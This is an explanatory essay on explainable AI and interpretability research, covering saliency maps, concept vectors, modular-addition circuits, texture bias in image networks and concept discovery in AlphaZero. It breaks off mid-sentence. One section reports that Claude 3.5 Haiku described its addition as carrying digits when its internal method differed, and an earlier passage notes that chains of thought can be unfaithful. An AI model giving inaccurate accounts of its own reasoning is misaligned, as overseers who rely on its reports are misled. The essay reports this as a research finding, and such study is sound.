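# Explainable AI as a research programme: why study what models understand, and why its priority is disputed

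## What is explainable AI, and what do its researchers want to find out?

Explainable AI, or explainability, is research and tools that aim to show people how a model behaves and why it gives its outputs. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) define it similarly in *Position*, where the intended audience is the model's developers, its end users and anyone else with a stake in it. Interpretability is the study of what a model has learned and how it computes. The two overlap, and many papers use the words loosely, but interpretability research need not help any end user.

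### Why a trained network is opaque

A conventional program for sorting photographs consists of rules that somebody wrote. If it files a horse under "car", a programmer can look for the faulty rule. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps, with no handwritten sorting rules to check. The coefficients in these steps, called weights or parameters, start out as more or less arbitrary numbers. In training, a program feeds the network labelled examples, measures how far each output is from the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the network sorts photographs well, but nobody chose the final weights. Kästner and Crook point out in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that there may be billions of them.

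Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown rather than built, and note that researchers can read each weight exactly, repeat any run perfectly and alter any number partway through a computation. A biologist in the same position would know every reaction in every cell. Yet researchers typically do not know how a network does its task. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, asks his audience to picture a program with variables such as "is_wheel" and "is_car" whose definitions are all question marks. The weights should supply the definitions, but a weight that joins two neurons (the network's small computing units) means little until someone knows what the neurons respond to.

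While processing an input, a network computes internal numbers called activations. These change with each input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed after training. Much of the research described here is an attempt to interpret activations.

### Questions to put to an image classifier

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined why a classifier trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs answered "horse". The model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of learned model, and not a neural network. It recognised horses very accurately on the test pictures.

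One way to explain an image classifier's output is to identify which pixels mattered. Feature attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to an output, and the scores drawn over an image form a saliency map. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides the classifier's score f(x) among the pixels, so that their relevances R₁, R₂ and so on add up to f(x). (Other saliency methods use the gradient, which measures how much the score would move if a given pixel changed slightly.) For certain horse pictures, the map highlighted the lower left corner, well away from the horse, where a source tag gave the photograph's origin in text. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed until then.

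A map like this suggests a cause, which researchers can test by checking which changes to the input alter the answer. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". Counterfactual explanations apply the same idea to decisions about people by describing which changes to the input data would have produced the outcome the person wanted.

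*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that also works by changing inputs. It varies one input slightly, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model that approximates the original model near that input. To test whether such explanations help people, Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow. More than a third of the participants trusted it before they saw explanations, and substantially fewer did afterwards, though the sample was small.

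These answers concern single pictures, but one may also want to know what general strategy the classifier learned. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed saliency maps for all the horse pictures and used an algorithm to group similar maps. The maps fell into four groups, which highlighted a horse with its rider, a source tag in upright pictures, a source tag in wide pictures, and the wooden hurdles and other trappings of riding. The same procedure revealed that a neural network trained on the same photographs used blue borders as a sign of an aeroplane, which a manual inspection of its saliency maps had missed. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of the others, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue.

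None of these methods yields a concept such as "striped", because they work with pixels. Researchers also want to know which concepts were active inside a neural network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, using GoogleNet, a widely used image network, with zebras as one of their cases. They collected pictures of striped things and a contrasting set (random pictures, or pictures of other textures such as dots), ran both through the network and recorded the activations at one layer. Then they trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. A simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations is called a probe. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is a concept vector, meaning a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept.

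With the vector in hand they could measure how much the concept matters. Let f(x) be the activations that picture x produces at the chosen layer, h the rest of the network's computation up to its score for "zebra", and v the concept vector scaled to length one. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is then

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

and it is positive when a small push of the activations towards "striped" would raise the score. The reported figure is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive, so it records how often stripes help and not how much. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector. For that reason Kim and colleagues retrained each vector many times, typically 500, and kept a concept only if its score differed reliably from 0.5. "Dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer and failed this test; "striped" came out on top wherever the vectors passed.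 *FastCAV* (2025), which offers a faster way to compute the vectors, again found "striped" influencing the zebra class.

The formula concerns a tiny, hypothetical change to a model's activations. In steering, researchers make a large, real change to them, adding or subtracting a vector to alter the model's behaviour.

### Reasons for a person, knowledge of a model

"Explainable" can refer to two separate aims. A person who receives a decision may want the reasons for it, while a scientist may want to know how the model works in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that much earlier research explained networks' results to help with a task such as medical diagnosis. They instead want to explain the networks themselves.

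Kästner and Crook give an example in which researchers could explain a single output without understanding how the whole model works. CLIP is a model trained to match images with the text that accompanies them on the internet. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A saliency map would correctly highlight the label, which gives the reason for that output, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures and to written words, which made the mistake easy to predict. Kästner and Crook argue that this matters for safety in general, because tests cannot cover every input and only knowledge of how the whole system works lets people anticipate how it will handle new ones.

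Still, one method can serve both aims. Kim and colleagues applied concept vectors to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a scale from 0 to 4. At grade 1 the model was sensitive to aneurysms, which doctors associate with a more severe grade, and it often marked grade 1 patients as grade 2. This finding described the model and also gave the doctor they consulted a reason she could use. She said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less importance at that grade.

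All the methods described so far give post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. The alternative is an interpretable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, built so that a person can follow its decision rule directly. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but add that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way. Kim and colleagues point out that a firm with an accurate model already in service may not want to pay to replace it.

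An interpretable model is its own explanation, but a post-hoc explanation can sound plausible without being faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard than many do. They require an explanation's steps to match the steps inside the model, as well as predict the right outputs, because two different procedures can give the same answers. Faithfulness is a pressing issue for language models, which can write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. This text reads like an explanation, but it is more output from the same opaque system, and researchers have found several kinds of explanation unreliable.

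### How the field took shape

Early AI systems worked by logical inference on symbols and could print a trace of their steps. According to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, these traces did not satisfy users, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not in itself an explanation a person can use. The systems also proved too brittle for the real world, and the learned models that replaced them left no readable trace.

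By the mid-2010s, many papers claimed to make machine learning models interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that the word had no agreed meaning. Some researchers meant that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Others meant that each part of the model had a plain meaning, that the training procedure had provable properties, or only that someone could give a helpful explanation afterwards. A model can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Nobody can hold a linear model with thousands of inputs in mind, for example, although people commonly call linear models interpretable and deep networks not. Its weights can also mislead, since the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also receives the patient's age. Researchers' motives varied too. Some wanted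 grounds for trust, while others wanted clues about causes in the world or checks on fairness, and a method that serves one of these aims may do nothing for another.

The complaint still applies. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was for. These percentages are approximate because a language model read the papers, and it agreed with human readers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked.

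In the same year as Lipton's paper, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, issued a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. DARPA wanted learning techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The typical end user was an intelligence analyst who had to decide whether to follow up a machine's recommendation, or an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission. Trusting a system appropriately includes knowing when to doubt it. Gunning and Aha write that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly to signal an interest in the psychology of explanation.

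Work began in May 2017. Eleven teams developed methods, and a twelfth studied what makes an explanation good for people. Some teams modified deep networks to learn more explainable features, some built interpretable models, and some treated a finished model as a black box and inferred a simpler approximation from its behaviour. The programme assumed a tension between accuracy and explainability, which Gunning and Aha illustrate with a graph they call notional. It tested explanations in experiments that compared users who received them with users who did not. The programme ended in 2021, when Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) published a retrospective.

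Meanwhile, Olah and others were working on mechanistic interpretability, the part of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computation. Their work was not designed for end users, and Olah noted on a slide that reverse-engineering "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do". The essay *Zoom In* proposed studying single neurons and weights as a biologist studies cells, for thousands of hours if necessary. It traced how neurons that respond to wheels and windows in an image network feed into one that responds to cars. This is an example of a circuit, a set of connected internal components that together carry out an identifiable step of computation.

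Individual neurons turned out to be hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to unrelated concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The leading hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Concepts then interfere with each other slightly, which does little harm if few are active at once. To recover the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. This method does not require them to choose concepts in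 advance, as Kim and colleagues did with "striped", but they must then work out what each item stands for.

This line of research has since become central to the field. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 31% of the papers dealt with concept-based explanation, which includes sparse autoencoders, and 19% with mechanistic interpretability, compared with 18% for feature attribution. The categories overlap.

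### Who takes part

Academic researchers include philosophers and psychologists as well as computer scientists. AI companies also have interpretability teams, and Olah was on OpenAI's when he gave his talk. Company and university researchers sometimes work together. Moshkovitz and her co-authors, for example, work at Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Bosch, eBay and three universities. Governments are involved too. DARPA funds research, and the UK AI Security Institute employs Ayonrinde.

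Another group is developers, meaning anyone who builds, trains or deploys AI systems as a product. Engineers who train a model have its weights, its activations and usually its training data, so they could in principle use any method described above. A firm that builds a product on another company's closed model has none of these, so it can't use probes, sparse autoencoders or gradient-based saliency maps. It can vary the inputs and observe the outputs, which Bereska and Gavves consider practical for proprietary models but uninformative about the process inside. It can also read any chain of thought the supplier makes visible.

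## Why study a model as if it were an alien intelligence?

Been Kim, a research scientist at Google Brain and the lead author of the concept-vector study of zebras, wants researchers to study models the way other disciplines study humans. In an essay from the turn of 2023, headed *Been Kim*, she calls models "complex aliens". She recommends more distance than readers tend to keep from a chain of thought, which is easy to read as a colleague's report on her own reasoning.

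Kim starts from the disappointing results of explanation tools that researchers had built largely by intuition. One tool, for instance, scored whole patches of a picture instead of single pixels because it seemed likely that people would find patches easier to follow. Many such tools behaved unexpectedly, and some gave explanations of an untrained network that looked just like those of a trained one. Kim concludes that the builders knew too little about what they were trying to explain. She compares them with drug developers, who also rely on trial and error but can draw on biology and genetics, incomplete as those sciences are. The builders of explanation tools had no comparable science to use. She still wants the engineering to continue, because it also prompts theoretical work. For example, the success of convolutional networks in 2012 led to many papers on why that design works.

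Most of the methods she has in mind come from research on people. Researchers can watch from a distance, for example by letting several AI agents interact and noting what behaviour emerges. They can also intervene and see what changes, or examine a model's internals, which is the counterpart of operating on a person. And because models, unlike people, are "made of math", theorists can try to prove how they must behave.

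Intervention of this kind is older than Kim's essay. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, from October 2016, describes how Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a neural network in 1991 to steer a Humvee by having it record how he drove. One day the vehicle swerved as it approached a bridge. Pomerleau found the reason only after testing the network's responses to many pictures. It had been using the roadside grass to judge the road's direction, and this failed at the bridge.

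The same article quotes Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, who made the alien comparison years before Kim. He imagined us meeting an intelligent species whose eyes had receptors for a fourth primary colour besides red, green and blue. These creatures would find it hard to explain how they see the world, and we would find it very hard to understand. Lipson expects computers to have similar trouble explaining things to us, and says that at some point "it's like explaining Shakespeare to a dog." Kim is more hopeful, and looks forward to inventing ways to communicate with the aliens.

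Both assume that a trained model solves problems in its own way. Researchers can test this most cleanly on tasks small enough that they can analyze the whole network.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division, so modulo 12, as on a clock face, 7 + 8 = 3. The network received each number as a bare symbol, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

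At first the model memorised the training pairs, answering them perfectly but doing badly on pairs it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. By then it must have found a general method, which Nanda and colleagues set out to identify.

The network places each number on a circle and adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. These add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock.

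In the network, sines and cosines stand in for the angles. Choose a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. The network first turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and does the same for b. It then combines the pairs by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally it gives every candidate answer c the score

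cos(w(a+b−c))

and this reaches its maximum, 1, when c is the right answer. In the clock example, the candidate 3 scores 1, the candidate 4 scores cos 30°, or about 0.87, and the candidate 9, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the dial a single circle is too crude. At k = 1 the right answer scores 1 and its immediate neighbours score 0.998, so a little noise would be enough to mix them up. The network in fact relied on five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14, one step along the number line turns the hand by about 45°, and the neighbours drop to 0.71. An answer that is off by 8 still does well there, because 8 × 14 = 112 steps come to almost a full turn, and it scores 0.998. But at k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If one simply adds up the five cosines, the right answer gets 5 and the answer that is off by 8 gets about 1.4. (The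 real network does not weight the circles quite equally.)

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. They also replaced the network's own scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and the error on the test pairs went down.

This method is the network's own, in the sense that nobody programmed it in or would teach it to a child. Yet a student who remembers some trigonometry can follow every step, which Lipson's fourth colour would not lead us to expect.

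### Clocks and pizzas

The identities above multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. A transformer can do this with attention, the component that sets how much each part of the input affects the processing of another part. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention held constant. The ordinary one learned the clock method. The other also arranged the numbers in circles, but then took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead of adding their angles.

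On the 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies inside the dial, in the direction of half past seven. The midpoint between 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards half past one. Both pairs add up to 3 modulo 12. So do 12 and 3, whose midpoint also lies towards half past one but closer to the centre. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying which line the midpoint lies on. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

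The method has a weak spot. The numbers 1 and 7 face each other across the dial, and so do 2 and 8. Their midpoints both fall on the dead centre, where all the lines meet, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. A pizza network's score for a candidate c therefore has an extra factor,

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

which shrinks to nothing as the two numbers move to opposite sides. The factor gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the methods apart. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. With one circle the network got only 32.8% of the sums right. With three it got 91.4%, since a pair that is opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

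As the researchers varied the width of the network and the strength of its attention, the trained networks switched abruptly between the clock and pizza algorithms. Many ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some arranged the numbers in a line or a looping curve instead of a circle. This variation makes it hard to learn about models in general by studying just one.

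How awkward this is depends on what counts as a different method. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out one algorithm, just as two programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. They describe the common algorithm as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

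Networks use a looser method, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to a family of evenly spaced candidates. In Nanda's network, frequency 14 favours the right answer and numbers 8, 16 or 24 away from it, while at frequency 35 the spacing is 42. The right answer is the one candidate that does best in every family. McCracken and colleagues found that the neurons of clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all pick out such families, and that the number of frequencies in all three grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The networks therefore calculate the same thing in different ways, so it is accurate to describe them either as alike or as different.

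Sometimes a model's strangeness comes from the analyst's tools. Earlier researchers who examined networks that had learned to multiply modulo 113 found a dense jumble of frequencies, which suggested a less intelligible method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to their use of frequencies suited to addition. Modulo a prime number, one can write every number except zero as a power of one suitable base, and so multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For example, modulo 7 with 3 as the base, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves 5. Analysing a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113 by frequencies over the exponents reveals a sparse, readable structure and shows that the model adds exponents, much as a slide rule does.

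### How a language model adds 36 and 59

These small networks had to discover how to do arithmetic without being taught a method. A language model could learn the human method, because it trains on a lot of text in which people describe how to add. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, when it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working.

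The model calculates the sum along parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92. Another works out only the last digit, using a component that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together, the paths give 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5. The same last-digit component was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a journal citation where the model had to supply the year volume 36 appeared. When the researchers swapped in the component for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the component affects the answer.

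Then they asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic directly, without examples of the internal steps, so its explanation need not match its method.

This is probably the best single argument for Kim's attitude. The model's explanation was a fluent and correct description of how people add, but not of what the model had done. Still, the method is less foreign than it may sound. Many people know single-digit sums by heart, and many make a rough estimate to check a result, although they would not normally combine the two in this way. Anthropic also warns that its technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows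 may be an artefact of the tools. Other paths that no one has seen may therefore contribute to the sum.

### Texture and shape

Kim's own example of a useful fact about the aliens comes from vision. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures in which an object's shape and surface disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed each picture to people in a laboratory for 300 milliseconds and asked them to pick one of 16 categories. They also gave the same pictures to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Convolutional networks were then the usual design for image recognition. All four had correctly recognised the original objects and textures used to make the pictures.

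People went by shape 95.9% of the time. The network ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time and otherwise went by texture, so it labelled the cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant. VGG-16 went by shape 17.2% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%. These percentages count only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. A substantial share of the pictures were hard for both people and networks and drew answers that matched neither.

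The result matters for anyone reading a saliency map. Kim points out that a network may have been responding to an elephant's skin even when the highlighted pixels trace its outline, and that a reader would know to suspect this only from a study of how such networks behave in general.

She calls the preference an inductive bias, meaning a tendency that a class of models has because of its architecture or the way people optimise it. But the experiments suggest that much of the preference comes from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which left the shapes mostly intact but made the textures useless as clues. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 chose shape 81% of the time, with its architecture unchanged. They also tested a network that can only take in patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small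 to show most shapes. The right label was among its top five guesses for 70% of the pictures in ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% in the repainted version. So a network can do rather well on ordinary photographs using texture alone, and nothing in the training penalised it for doing so.

The networks also did not need texture to do well. A ResNet-50 trained on both versions, and then a little more on the ordinary one, was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the standard network (76.7% against 76.1%) and clearly better as a basis for locating objects in pictures.

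All four designs date from 2012 to 2015, so the percentages don't necessarily describe today's vision models. Researchers still regard a preference for shape as something they have to add, at least to convolutional networks. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) proposes adding it by modifying one of the network's standard operations, without using repainted photographs.

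### Human concepts in AlphaZero

If models were thoroughly alien, we would expect this to be clearest in a model trained without human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including Kim and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked inside it for human concepts. They chose AlphaZero because the networks in which human concepts had previously been found were trained on human data, often with human categories as labels, so finding those concepts was not very surprising.

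The researchers needed concepts that a computer could score. They took many from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose programmers had written explicit formulas for concepts such as king safety and piece mobility, and wrote 116 more themselves. They then collected positions from 100,000 games in a database of human play. For each concept, they trained probes to predict the score from AlphaZero's activations at each of its 20 layers and at many points in its training. Because a probe may succeed for trivial reasons, they also trained some probes on the raw board position and others to predict random numbers, for comparison.

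Many of the concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the board, which indicates that the network computes something close to them. According to Nanda and colleagues' summary, many human concepts appeared between 10,000 and 30,000 steps into a training run of a million. AlphaZero's judgement of who was winning depended at first mainly on material, meaning the pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important later, an order many human beginners would recognise. When the researchers repeated the training from scratch, the concepts developed in much the same way. However, AlphaZero's preferences in the opening did not follow the history of human play.

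McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe establishes only a correlation between a concept and the activations, so AlphaZero might carry the information without using it to choose a move. The probes could also usually recover only part of a concept's score. And a probe can find only what somebody has thought to look for, so a search based on Stockfish's formulas will miss any ideas AlphaZero has that no chess player has had. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched for such ideas, found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, and gave the resulting concepts to four leading grandmasters to study.

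AlphaZero therefore seems partly familiar and partly unfamiliar. The familiar part may come more from chess itself than from any similarity between minds, because the rules make an exposed king a liability for any player.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

The consistency between AlphaZero's two training runs bears on the universality hypothesis. As McCracken and colleagues describe it, networks that learn related tasks converge on similar internal solutions, whatever their architecture and random starting values. This matters for Kim's programme because, if the hypothesis is true, what researchers learn from one network will hold for others. Otherwise, they may have to start again with each new model.

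Experiments on arithmetic offer some support. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes transformers whose weights can take only two or three values. When trained on modular addition, they still tended to learn a similar method based on sines and cosines, though they were no easier to understand and, if anything, the extra noise made them harder. But after one group of researchers proposed a single algorithm for both modular addition and the reordering of lists, a second group analysed networks trained on list reordering under identical conditions and found a different algorithm. McCracken and colleagues think their own, more abstract account can accommodate that result too, but they present universality across such tasks as a conjecture for others to test. Toy problems with one right answer cannot settle whether it holds for large models trained on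 text or photographs.

Networks that agree with each other may still disagree with people. In 2014 a team led by the computer scientist Jeff Clune generated images that people see as random noise or abstract patterns but that networks confidently label as objects. A network might label black and yellow stripes a school bus, for example. Scientific American reports that networks trained on different data responded to these images in the same way. All four networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared with people also shared the preference for texture.

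### Where the comparison misleads

"Treat it as an alien" is good advice about method. Researchers found the rotating clock by looking for periodic patterns in a network's weights and activations, and confirmed it by removing frequencies. They exposed image classifiers' preference for texture by using pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, much as a psychologist might study an infant. They could not ask these networks how they worked. They could ask Claude how it added numbers, but its explanation was wrong.

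The alien comparison is much less good as a description of what models are. An alien's history would not depend on us, but people choose what a network trains on and what counts as a correct answer. By choosing differently, Geirhos and colleagues made a network that had relied on texture rely on shape instead. Researchers routinely retrain networks in this way to find out which habits came from training, an experiment no anthropologist could run on a person's upbringing.

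Language models fit the description of an alien intelligence less well than other models do, because they learn from human writing. When Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same internal components for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. The model represented these ordinary human concepts in a form that did not depend on the language. In the addition example, only the method of getting from question to answer was unfamiliar. Because a model can use familiar concepts in an unfamiliar method, it would be a mistake to infer how human its concepts are from how human its method is, or the reverse.

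Lipson's fourth colour analogy is also misleading because it attributes the difficulty to a missing sense. People already have the faculties they need to follow the clock, the pizza or the addition of exponents. They lacked the right description, which turned out to be short. For larger models, there may be no short description to find. Lipson helped to build Eureqa, a program that rediscovered laws of Newtonian physics from observations of pendulums. He counts simplicity among its advantages, because its models usually have a dozen parameters, while a neural network has millions.

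Human expertise can be just as hard to put into words. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat observes that doctors can give some reasons for a diagnosis if asked, but a good doctor takes 20 years to train because the information is not in books. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, adds that we trust our brains without knowing how they work, and he takes this as a reason not to worry too much about black boxes. It could equally be a reason to study them the way neuroscientists study brains. That work is slow, and in 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words.

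## Can people learn from a model what no person knew?

Strong chess players already learn from AlphaZero by studying its games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations directly for new ideas to teach to grandmasters. Kim co-wrote the paper, which applies her "aliens" programme to a model that plays chess better than people do.

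The paper starts from a diagram of two overlapping circles. Circle H stands for what humans represent, meaning their concepts, their knowledge and the abilities that depend on them, and circle M stands for the same things in a machine. The overlap, M∩H, contains what both have, such as the notion of king safety that earlier researchers found in AlphaZero. H−M is what only people have, and M−H is what only the machine has. The usual example of M−H is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people have yet to understand the general concept behind it.

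Schut and her co-authors complain that interpretability research has mostly tried to "shoehorn" M into the overlap. This happens with saliency maps as well as probes, because the viewer has to decide what the highlighted pixels mean and will choose from the concepts she already has.

The diagram makes the border look sharper than it is. Hewitt and colleagues expect even concepts in the overlap to differ on close inspection. Schut and colleagues also count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so a new combination of familiar ideas can belong to M−H.

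### From a search tree to a concept

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network rates the possible moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these ratings to explore continuations. For any position, the search produces a top-rated line of play and other lines that it explored but rated lower. If AlphaZero chooses a line because it serves some plan, then some pattern in the network's activations should be stronger along that line than along a rejected one.

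Let z⁺ₜ be the activations at one layer of the network t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ those at the same point in a rejected line. The researchers look for a concept vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the constraint requires at least as much of it in the preferred line at every step. ‖v‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the sizes of v's entries, ignoring their signs. Minimising it tends to set most entries to zero, which suits the paper's definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant attached. (Some further condition has to rule out a vector made entirely of zeros, which satisfies the inequality trivially.)

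Suppose a layer had only three neurons, with activations 5, 2 and 1 in the preferred line and 1, 2 and 3 in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives the preferred line 5 and the rejected line 1, a gap of 4. The vector (1, 1, 0) gives them 7 and 3, which is also a gap of 4, but its norm is 2 instead of 1. The minimisation drops the second neuron because it adds nothing to the gap.

Many vectors satisfy the inequalities from a single pair of lines. Schut and colleagues therefore add rejected lines that branch off one move later, two moves later and so on, each with its own inequalities. This reduces noise and makes it less likely that v mixes several concepts. If a plan is meant to prevent something, they reverse the inequalities. They discard a pair if AlphaZero rates its two lines about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

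These constraints don't refer to human concepts, but they also don't guarantee that the result is new. To make a new concept more likely, the researchers used positions from AlphaZero's games where the network chose a different move from an earlier version of itself. That version was 75 points weaker on the Elo scale of chess ratings, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 61%. Any concept that explains such a difference probably developed late in training. The researchers also compared how many independent directions the network's activations spanned when it processed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games. In both layers they searched, the number was higher for AlphaZero's games, at 8,269 versus 7,857 in layer 19 and 6,771 versus 6,544 in layer 23.

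Next they tested whether each candidate was teachable. The student was an earlier training snapshot of AlphaZero that chose the finished AlphaZero's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions exemplifying the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. If a candidate vector is noise, its positions have nothing in common, so practice on some should not help with the rest. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. Fifty passes through a small set of concept positions brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

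In this test, however, students trained on concept positions also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the concept positions being good general chess lessons, rather than from the particular idea they share.

The last filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each vector from the main directions in the activations for AlphaZero's games, and then from those for human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. A plan could therefore count as novel because grandmasters seldom choose it, even if they understand it well.

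To turn a surviving vector into lessons, the researchers looked for other positions in which the same inequalities hold. They made each position into a chess puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

### Four grandmasters

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have won a world championship title of some kind. In the first phase they solved puzzles unaided. In the second they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and in the third they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A random draw assigned puzzles to the first or third phase. The players never saw labels identifying a puzzle's concept. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, for a total of 36 to 48 puzzles, counting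 repeats.

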